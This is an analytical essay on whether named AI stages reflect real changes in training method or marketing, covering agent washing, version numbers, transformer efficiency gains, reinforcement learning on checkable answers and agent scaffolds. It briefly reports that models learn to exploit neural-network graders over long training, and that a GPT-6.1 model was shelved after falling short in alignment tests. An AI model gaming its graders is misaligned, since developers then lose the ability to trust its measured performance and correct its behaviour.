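Nvidia and Salesforce behaved as the marketing view predicts, but a company that had built something new would also name it, announce it with some excitement and try to sell it, as OpenAI did with o1. The timing of a label and the seller's motive therefore don't show whether a product is new or just rebranded. "Deep learning" is on Haigh's list of brands that the neural network community developed for itself, yet it refers to one of the best-supported changes of method in this history. Haigh also describes AI, in Communications of the ACM, as a brand that was invented to win funding for a summer workshop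 and grew into one of the most prestigious fields in computer science.

ChatGPT, the most famous boundary in popular stage models, also fits the marketing view poorly, because public use came before the marketing. Haigh reports that before the launch OpenAI's executives called it a "low key research preview", a simple conversational front end for a model the company already had. OpenAI and its competitors put chatbots at the centre of their plans only after ChatGPT became popular with the public.

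### Real agents and rebranded ones

By mid-2025, so many products were called "agents" that Gartner tried to estimate how many deserved the label. In a June press release, Gartner (2025) defined "agent washing" as the rebranding of existing products, such as chatbots and assistants, that lack substantial agentic capabilities. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agentic AI were real, which is less than 7% if "thousands" means at least two thousand.

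The release doesn't explain how Gartner reached the figure or decided which vendors were genuine, so the figure is best read as an informed opinion. Gartner also has a commercial interest in the claim. Pollock and Williams's *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future* describes it as the clear leader of a $6 billion industry, and if most vendors are pretending, buyers have a good reason to pay for help finding the genuine ones. The same release advertised Gartner's reports and conferences.

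Two months later, Gartner (2025) published its own model of agentic AI, with five stages running from assistants in every application to a "new normal" in which office workers create agents on demand. It told software executives that they had three to six months to settle their strategy or risk falling behind. Gartner had predicted in June that 33% of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028, but in August it predicted that 40% would have task-specific agents by the end of 2026. "Task-specific agents" may be a looser category than "agentic AI", but Gartner should explain the difference, since it has complained about loose use of such terms.

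Forecasts like these carry little risk for the forecaster. Pollock and Williams describe a Gartner analyst who read out his old predictions to an audience of more than 200 people. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. Few people raised their hands when he asked who thought this had come true. He conceded some points, defended others and got plenty of laughs.

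Customers can also remain hopeful about agents after vendors' products disappoint them. In an October survey of people who manage marketing technology, Gartner (2025) found that 45% of those trying or using agents thought vendors' products fell short of the promised business performance, but 89% of the same group expected their own agent projects to bring significant benefits.

Still, vendors gain by passing off a chatbot as an agent only if buyers believe agents can do more, and this agent washing is misleading only because some agents can. Even the sceptical June release called agentic AI a "leap forward" in capability. Gartner's low figure is therefore good evidence that most uses of the label in 2025 were marketing, but no evidence that all were.

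A label can quickly lose its value with investors, as "agent" did in China. TMTPost's *Agent的坠落，只用了一个夏天*, an August 2026 article whose title means roughly "The fall of agents took just one summer", reports that some start-ups raised money in 2025 with no product or revenue. It counts 83 investment deals for Chinese agent companies in the first half of 2026, up 131% on a year earlier. Then, within about a month, many venture investors lost interest and turned to robots and AI for science.

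Investors pulled back because AI coding tools had made software so cheap to produce that a decent product no longer impressed anyone, and because they expected the big model developers to absorb whatever start-ups built. They had not decided that agents didn't work. In one example from the article, a start-up might spend three months perfecting an agent for reviewing contracts, and Claude could offer the same thing as a built-in skill a day later. Monthly visits to Manus, a well-known independent agent, fell from 28 million to 23 million, while Tencent's WorkBuddy reached about 21 million in June. The evidence about investors' mood is anecdotal, and at least one of them had already cut back in 2025. But "agent" seems to have stopped attracting money partly because agents had become common, which would mean that a label can lose its appeal while use of the technology grows.

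Much of the money went next to robots, which Huang had named as the next stage 19 months earlier. He may have seen where the technology was going, or investors may have moved on to the next name on the list. It isn't possible to tell which explanation is right from the number of deals.

### Next stages in academic papers

Researchers with no product to sell coin stages too. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) call "Cognitive AI" the next stage after agentic AI, which they date from 2024. Cognitive AI would have lasting memory, monitor its own reasoning and keep learning from experience. Their table of earlier stages lists the main limitations of each, and the next stage is supposed to overcome some of them. Anyone can extend a sequence like this indefinitely, because every system has limitations and a new stage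 can always be named for overcoming them. The paper also proposes an architecture for Cognitive AI, so the final stage again resembles what the people naming it have to offer, though these researchers are competing for attention and citations instead of customers.

Kriuk (2026) is unusually open in saying that the purpose of his book, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, is to name a "missing stage" between narrow and general AI. He defines Artificial Adaptive Intelligence as AI that performs competitively on a wide range of tasks without needing humans to set any hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose, such as how strongly a network adjusts its weights after each mistake. Kriuk counts at least a dozen such choices in putting an ordinary deep learning system into use, and admits that no system has yet eliminated them.

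Kriuk's definition makes adaptiveness a matter of degree, which is odd for something he calls a stage, but it gives sceptics something to count. A developer who claimed to have reached his stage would have to show that nobody had tuned the system, whereas Benioff only had to announce his third wave. Although Kriuk wants his term to catch on as much as any vendor does, it is much easier to test than Benioff's.

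### What a version number tells a reader

Version numbers are the most common stage labels, and for a few years OpenAI's corresponded to large increases in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 in 2019, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. Compute grew very roughly a hundredfold with each whole number, and many people came to expect the same increase for GPT-5.

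By 2025, the number in a GPT model's name was no longer a measure of its size. In September of that year, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. OpenAI had probably used a smaller model and concentrated on post-training, where extra compute brought better returns. GPT-5 was still the more capable model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so the drop in scale may have been temporary.

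| Change of name | What changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | Over 100 times more training compute |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Roughly 70 times more training compute |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | Less training compute, better results |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol | Same overall benchmark score, at about 15% of the cost per task |

Gaps in the numbering can have causes unrelated to progress. OpenAI went straight from o1 to o3, and Altman said it had skipped o2 out of respect for the telephone company of that name. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Customers who saw only the released models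 could not tell from the numbers that anything had gone wrong.

Version numbers are no more reliable for comparing models from the same company. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives results on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat the human professional on 41.3% of them, while Claude Opus 5.5, which has the higher version number, did so on about 21%. Fable and Opus are separate product lines, and their version numbers aren't on a common scale.

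Developers now use a version number to mark a model as the successor to a lower-numbered one in the same line. Readers can't tell from the number how much compute went into the model or whether the training method changed, and a small increase can accompany a large change. Artificial Analysis (November 2026) found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, a nearly sevenfold reduction between models whose version numbers differ by only 0.2. For someone running thousands of tasks a day, that reduction could easily matter more than the move from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

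## Tests for a turning point in method

Supporters of the three views can agree on every fact about an event and still disagree about whether it was a boundary, because each view looks for a different kind of change. These five tests draw on all three:

- Recipe test: the training objective, the architecture or the main input changed.
- Matching test: the old recipe cannot match the new one with a similar amount of compute.
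- Trend test: independent measures show a trend break.
- Skills test: rivals adopt the method, and skills that suited the old one lose value.
- Dating test: the change has a date that does not depend on a product launch.

### Changes in the recipe

Under the recipe test, a new stage of method requires a change in the training objective (what a model has to get right during training), the architecture (the arrangement of the network) or the main input (usually data). But this test alone would count too many changes as turning points. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and OLMo 2, an open model that represents the recipes of 2025, developers changed the procedure for adjusting the weights, the way the network keeps track of word order and much else, and nobody has named a stage after any of these changes.

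Genewein and colleagues use a much stricter test, reserving "paradigm shift" for dramatic changes such as completely new architectures or ways of optimising a network. They treat nearly unlimited context and continual learning as evolutions of the current paradigm, even though they expect human-level AI to need some of these changes.

Data is the hardest part to judge because it tends to improve gradually. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better model recipes. Most of the newer collections were better-filtered selections from the same scrapes of the web. Because the main input was web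 text throughout, a strict recipe test would find no boundary in the data and would miss the larger of the two gains.

That comparison may overstate the importance of data, since small models benefit most from careful filtering. Patel and Han also think better model recipes mattered mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, an effect that an experiment at this scale can't measure.

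### Compute-equivalent gain

The matching test matters because developers could ignore a new method if the old one would do just as well with more compute. Researchers measure the new method's advantage by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. If the old method needs 10²⁵ operations to reach a score that the new one reaches with 10²⁴, the gain is 10.

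There is no natural cut-off above which a gain becomes a turning point, but gains can be compared with the ordinary growth of training compute. At Epoch AI's rate of 4.4-fold a year, a tenfold gain equals about a year and a half of that growth, and a 77-fold gain equals nearly three years.

Refinements to one kind of method can also add up to a large gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, largely through a series of improved designs for the same broad kind of network. The matching test should therefore compare two particular methods rather than two years, since comparing years would count almost any long period of refinement as a turning point.

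Even between two fixed methods, the gain can vary with the amount of compute. Suppose a researcher plots the performance of each method against compute on a logarithmic scale. If the two lines are parallel, the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the new method's line is steeper, its advantage grows with the size of the training run, and a small experiment will understate the advantage in larger runs.

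### A few large changes or many small ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested which of these pictures fits language models. Ho and colleagues had compared 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which amounts to about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions produced that gain.

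The first tests were ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time and measure how much extra compute the model then needs. Most changes to a small transformer reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Together, including the move to the transformer itself, they reduced compute by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older network, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

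The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard design for language before 2017. It reads text one word at a time and updates a memory as it goes. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare the words in a passage directly with one another, so a computer can process them together during training.

Gundlach and colleagues next trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers, and fitted the results to

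*L* − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

Here *L* is the error in predicting text, *C* is training compute, *A* is a constant and 1.9 is the estimated error of even a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent *a*, which sets how quickly compute reduces the error, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Those two exponents imply that a transformer can match an LSTM trained with compute *C* by using an amount proportional to *C*^0.72. The efficiency gain is therefore proportional to *C*^0.28, so it grows about 3.6-fold with every hundredfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated a gain of about 77-fold for the compute budgets of 2017. By contrast, undoing four later refinements to the transformer hardly changed the exponent.

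The other large change was in how developers split a compute budget between network size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most additional compute into a bigger network. In 2022, DeepMind's researchers, with a model called Chinchilla, found that the network and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The table shows how Gundlach and colleagues divide the total gain at 2023 budgets. They calculate the shares on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply.

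| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of network and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 | 100% |

This is good evidence that stages are real, and Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as more punctuated than smooth trends suggest. It could also explain the smooth trend. If one invention yields larger gains each year because budgets keep growing, a researcher who compares models by date will see steady algorithmic progress even if nobody has invented anything since.

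They illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, transformers that use only part of the network for each token. A series of such models trained with growing budgets improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not improve at all when measured against ordinary transformers, because its gain over them stays constant at a factor of 2.

Genewein and colleagues instead attribute the falling cost of a given performance largely to many incremental changes, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. The case for a few large changes also depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an earlier version of the study as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. To test how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, holding the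 error at the small end of their range fixed. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the transformer and the Chinchilla balance still accounted for most of it, so the ranking of the changes seems much more reliable than the size of their gains.

Mixture-of-experts may account for a larger share of the gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both, the gain grows with compute. This would lower the transformer's share, but it would also add mixture-of-experts to the short list of large changes.

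It is harder still to judge how good the old method could have become. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned descendant of the LSTM, in 672 training runs with models of up to seven billion parameters. xLSTM predicted text better for the same compute across the whole range. Beck and colleagues helped to develop xLSTM, and they did not compare it with mixture-of-experts models. Still, their result suggests that the LSTM of 2017 was a poor guide to what LSTM-based designs could achieve.

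The transformer's lead may partly reflect where researchers put their effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a related possibility, that developers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up at the time. Neither possibility shows that the LSTM of 2017 could have matched the transformer, since xLSTM was itself a new design that did not yet exist when the transformer appeared.

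The result also depends on which score the test uses. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, but note that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can make it far more useful without making pretraining more efficient. A matching test based only on prediction would miss that improvement.

### Trends and dates

The trend test guards against overrating a clever method that made little difference. It works best when the measure comes from someone other than the developer and covers a long enough period on both sides of the supposed break. Establishing that there was a break takes statistical tests.

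A capability trend can break without a new method. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a study of models that were not trained to reason, finds that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic improvements raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. On those figures, a sudden rise in spending on compute could easily speed up capability gains even if the method stayed the same.

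The opposite error is at least as likely, because overlapping S-curves can hide a change of method in a smooth trend. Makrehchi's proposed "forecastability test" checks only whether simple scaling models still predict performance, so it would miss a new method whose main effect was to keep performance in line with those predictions.

The dating test most directly addresses the suspicion that stages are marketing labels. If an event can be dated from a paper, a contest or a training run, it would have happened without any marketing. But a real change of method can fail the test if the laboratory keeps it secret until launch. OpenAI described o1's new training process on the day it released o1-preview, so outsiders could date the change only by the launch, although the training had come earlier.

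A turning point is also hard to date when a method's advantage keeps growing after its invention. If the transformer's advantage was about 77 in 2017 and 352 at the budgets of 2023, it became much more important years after it was invented. This may be why so many stage models put a boundary around 2020, a year without a comparable change of architecture.

### Skills that lose value

The skills test comes from Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson, who studied how new technologies upset established industries. In a 1986 article, quoted in Rothaermel and Hill's *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (2005), they defined a technological discontinuity as an advance so large that "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design" could make older technologies competitive. This definition is stricter than the matching test because it also allows for improvements to the old technology's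 design. If xLSTM counts as an improved LSTM, the transformer may pass the matching test but fail this definition.

They then divided discontinuities into competence-enhancing ones, which build on what people in the industry already know, and competence-destroying ones, which require new skills and knowledge, so that experience with the old technology is no longer much of an advantage. The electronic calculator is an extreme example of the second kind. The engineering knowledge of mechanical calculator makers lost its value, and so did their repair networks, since the electronic machines rarely needed servicing and ordinary office suppliers could sell them.

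A laboratory that retrains its staff and abandons years of work to adopt a new method presumably believes the method is better. This is useful evidence of a turning point in AI because it is harder to fake than a new product name. Adoption by rivals is stronger evidence, since they have especially little reason to support another company's marketing.

Adoption alone proves little, because people also copy fashions. Which companies prosper is also a poor test. Rothaermel and Hill argue that established firms can even benefit from a competence-destroying change if selling the new technology requires something they own. Drug companies, for example, formed alliances with biotechnology firms that had the new research skills but needed help bringing products to market. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, which compares two such changes in cancer drug research, adds that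 performance also depends on whether a firm can acquire the new skills. A large AI company with plenty of money can hire people who have them. A better test is therefore whether a specialist's old knowledge still helps to build a good system.

### AlexNet, the transformer and ChatGPT

Before 2012, the leading image-recognition systems used features that people had designed, such as summaries of the edges in part of a picture. A learning program then sorted images by those features. AlexNet learned its own features from about 1.2 million labelled photographs. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, its five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

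AlexNet passes the recipe test when compared with the methods then winning contests, but less clearly when compared with earlier networks of its kind, a kind that dated from the 1980s. The first comparison is better because those methods were the mainstream, and a stage model describes how most of a field works.

The matching test is hard to quantify. Hand-designed features don't improve much with more computing time, and Gundlach and colleagues note that a compute-equivalent gain may be undefined if the old method levels off too early. AlexNet passes the test informally. The evidence on the trend test is weak, because Grace calculated that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a trend based on two years of results. AlexNet does best on the skills test, because most entrants in the following year's contest used deep networks and expertise in designing features by hand quickly lost much of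 its value.

The transformer, which researchers at Google described in June 2017, passes the recipe test on architecture alone. It also passes the matching test against the LSTMs of its time, with an extrapolated gain of about 77-fold. Gundlach and colleagues cite another group's estimate of 20- to 50-fold at somewhat smaller compute budgets. However, Ho and colleagues' data neither confirm nor rule out a break. They compared about 90 versions of their statistical model and chose one that assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023, but versions in which the benefits of scale could change fitted almost as well.

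The transformer had mixed effects on existing skills. OpenAI and Google both built prominent language models on it within about a year and a half, and knowing how to design a good LSTM became much less useful. But the ability to train large networks, write code for graphics chips and prepare text became more valuable. Tushman and Anderson would probably have called this change mostly competence-enhancing. They also found that competence-destroying changes tend to come from newcomers. This fits the fact that AlexNet came from a university laboratory and the transformer from an established company, though two cases are a weak test of the theory.

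ChatGPT, launched on November 30, 2022, is the hard case because OpenAI trained it by nearly the same method as its earlier InstructGPT models. People ranked the models' answers, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model to score well with that network. OpenAI had made InstructGPT models the default on its paid service for developers in January 2022 and published the method in March. The main additions in ChatGPT were conversational training examples and a free public website.

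If there was a turning point in method here, it was training on human feedback, which made a large difference. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But InstructGPT came before ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already used similar feedback in 2020 to train models that summarise text. ChatGPT had no known advantage over its immediate predecessors that would have taken much extra compute to match.

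| Test | AlexNet (2012) | Transformer (2017) | ChatGPT (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Yes: learned features replaced hand-designed ones | Yes: attention replaced the LSTM's running memory | Barely: conversations added to an existing method |
| Matching | Probably, though the gain is hard to define | Yes, against the LSTMs of 2017 | No, against InstructGPT |
| Trend | Doubtful: too few earlier results | No clear break | None known at launch |
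| Skills | Yes, on both adoption and lost skills | Rivals adopted it; most skills kept their value | Rivals copied the product; few technical skills lost value |
| Dating | Yes: a contest result | Yes: a research paper | No: the date is the launch |

### When the tests disagree

No case passes all five tests cleanly, and counting passes is a poor way to decide. The matching test should carry the most weight, because a method that the old recipe could equal at similar cost is not a turning point, whatever the other tests show. The recipe test then identifies what changed. If a method passes both but no trend breaks, as with the transformer, it should still be considered a turning point, and the best conclusion is that the measure was too coarse or that the new method arrived in time to keep an existing trend going.

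A trend break without a change of recipe suggests that somebody spent more on compute or data. Wide adoption without a compute-equivalent gain is harder to interpret, because the method may improve something the chosen score doesn't measure, such as reliability. If nobody can find such a benefit, fashion is the more likely explanation. Failing only the dating test should count for little when the developer works in secret.

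ChatGPT fails the tests that matter most for method, but it still belongs in a history of AI. Before its launch, using a language model generally required a developer's account or a product built by someone who had one. Afterwards, teachers had to think about its effect on homework, and companies that had never considered language models were making plans for them. Researchers who had spent years on separate systems for summarising or answering questions had to compare them with one general chatbot. A history of education or office work can reasonably begin a period with the launch, though a history of training methods should begin it earlier.

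The two histories affect each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on Epoch AI's data, that AI laboratories' headcount has grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT's launch. The launch very probably contributed to the hiring, though the figure alone doesn't show this. More staff and money let laboratories try expensive ideas they might otherwise have put off, so ChatGPT may have brought later changes of method forward even though it wasn't one itself.

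## What changed in training with reasoning models and agents

With reasoning models, the main reward in reinforcement learning changed from people's preferences to a program's check that an answer is correct. Developers trained agents in a similar way on tasks that take many steps, but they also improved the software around the model, so it is harder to tell how much of the agent stage is a change of method.

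### RL on checkable answers

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1. The clearest public account of such training came in January 2025 from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started with a pretrained model and a large set of questions whose answers a program could check. In mathematics the program compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. They then repeated four steps:

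1. The model wrote 16 answers to the same question, each with its working. The answers differed because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. The program gave each answer a reward for being correct, and another for keeping the working separate from the final answer.
3. A formula compared each answer's reward with the average for the group.
4. The training algorithm adjusted the model's weights to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so.

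The formula in the third step gives each answer's "advantage":

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers in the group. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring the reward for layout. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

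The reward depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning that led to it. Training therefore makes habits like checking a result or starting again more common if they tend to produce correct answers, but it also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to grade reasoning because models learn to exploit such graders over a long training run.

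### o1 and R1-Zero

OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 how much this kind of training could achieve. Besides the large gains in mathematics already described, it reached a rating of 1,673 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, compared with 808 for GPT-4o. OpenAI put o1 at the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o at the 11th.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner experiment because the researchers skipped the usual fine-tuning on human-written examples before RL. Over 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to reconsider its own work, often after writing "wait". Accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the length limit. A sudden improvement can therefore come from changing one setting without changing the method.

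R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built the released model, R1, in several stages. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give scores for each stage in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in Nature. Fine-tuning on a small set of conversational examples lowered the score on AIME, the mathematics test, to 59.0%, and RL on reasoning problems then raised it to 74.0%. The last stage added rewards based on human preferences, so R1 combined the new kind of RL with the kind used to train ChatGPT. This stage hardly changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%, but raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers general requests, from 62.1% to 87.6%.

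Most of the techniques were older than o1, but making them work on a large, general language model was new. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) traces the techniques to a 2021 experiment in which models wrote intermediate results on a "scratchpad", to chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, and to STaR, a 2022 method that fine-tuned a model on its own successful reasoning. DeepSeek published the group-relative method in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. On the day of that release, Jason Rute observed in a chat thread started by Floris van Doorn (2024) that OpenAI's approach closely resembled what already worked in machine learning for theorem proving.

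### Did RL teach the models anything new?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving a problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

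Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model (the model before RL) solves each 5% of the time. After RL, the model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

RL has made the model nine times better on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more of the test if it gets enough attempts.

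Yue and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the result, because the researchers checked the hardest problems that the base model solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. By contrast, distillation, here meaning training on a stronger model's written reasoning, let a model solve problems beyond its base version.

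One reply is that pass@k detects new abilities poorly. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem is almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied, which can stop the model from solving other problems. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem is unsolvable, since a model that solves it once in 500 attempts would still fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. When Chen and colleagues instead trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times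 out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

That experiment used a form of RL that also learns from groups in which every answer is wrong, by making those answers less likely. DeepSeek's formula gives no signal for such groups, and Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, blame this for the limits Yue and colleagues found. They had a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems near the edge of the student's ability, trained the student on them, and then ran RL, for three rounds. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The recipe is useful, but the result is weak evidence about RL itself, because learning from a stronger model was already known to expand what a model can solve.

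Other researchers thought Yue and colleagues had tested too little RL. ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, trained a small model for thousands of steps, and *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) cites it as evidence that long training can bring out qualitatively new strategies. The gains stopped after about 3,000 steps. In *BroRL* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues restarted them by raising the number of attempts per question from 16 to 512. When a model makes only a few attempts, training can make correct answers it didn't try less likely, and this happens less often with more attempts. Some apparent limits of RL may therefore come from using too few attempts.

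Studies of what changes inside small models mostly support Yue and colleagues. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that a short period of RL mainly taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to present answers in the form the grader expected. The share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 53%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. A further 2,000 steps did improve the model's mathematics, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. They also tested the base version of a related model on 29 GSM8K problems that the model had got right only after RL, and it solved each of them within 64 attempts. These are school problems, so the result is weak evidence about hard ones. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), which also studied models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, concludes that RL made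 them better at exploiting what was already in the question rather than at reasoning beyond it.

Chess allows a more controlled test because researchers can decide exactly what the model sees in pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models on human games, fine-tuned them on sample reasoning and then used RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. Both sides of the dispute therefore seem to be right about different problems. The best share of the total budget to devote to RL also rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters.

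*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can build new lines of reasoning by improving the simpler steps within them. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 60% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time but almost never solved the whole problem, so whether to call the result a new skill or a sharper old one is partly a matter of definition.

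By 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus that RL's effect depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. RL makes the model more reliable on tasks it sometimes solves, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability. That seems right for the models researchers have tested, but most of them are small. The leading laboratories use far more compute and rarely release a base model alongside its RL-trained version, so outsiders cannot run the same test on their best models.

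The dispute matters less for deciding whether reasoning models are a new stage. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of 256 answers is right, but in practice the right answer is useful only if someone can pick it out. One way to choose is to take the most common answer, but this did not make up for GPT-4o's lack of reasoning training. With 64 attempts at each AIME problem, it raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while o1 scored 74.4% with a single attempt.

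### How much compute reasoning training was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. The researchers fitted a curve linking pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, it would need about nine times as much as GPT-4o used. Across several benchmarks, and with a similar comparison between two Claude models, the central estimate of the gain was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the cost of training.

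The new models also cost more to run. With extended thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text as without it, and Epoch AI attributes roughly half the gain to this longer thinking. The extra text adds to the cost of every question, unlike training, which a laboratory pays for once.

The estimate is rough because Epoch AI had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from and ignored other improvements in training. Epoch AI suggests that the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks, but Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolated figure of about 77 for the transformer suggests the opposite. The two figures don't show which change was bigger, because Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, while Epoch AI used test scores.

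The gain was also uneven. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning helped very little with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. It helped most on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and those tasks also suit this kind of RL.

### The scaffold and the model

An agent's performance depends on both the model and its scaffold. To see which matters more, researchers can hold one fixed and change the other. Many of these comparisons use SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software. A system solves a problem if its code changes make the project's tests pass.

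Early results showed that scaffolds mattered. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton gave GPT-4 Turbo commands designed for a language model, such as a file viewer that shows a limited number of lines. With these commands, the model solved 18% of a 300-problem subset, compared with 11% with only an ordinary command line. But simpler systems could do better than more elaborate agents. A few months later, Xia and colleagues published *Agentless* (2024), which took the model through a fixed procedure of finding the fault, writing repairs and testing them, instead of letting it choose each step. With GPT-4o, this solved 32% of the same problems, more than any open-source agent of the time.

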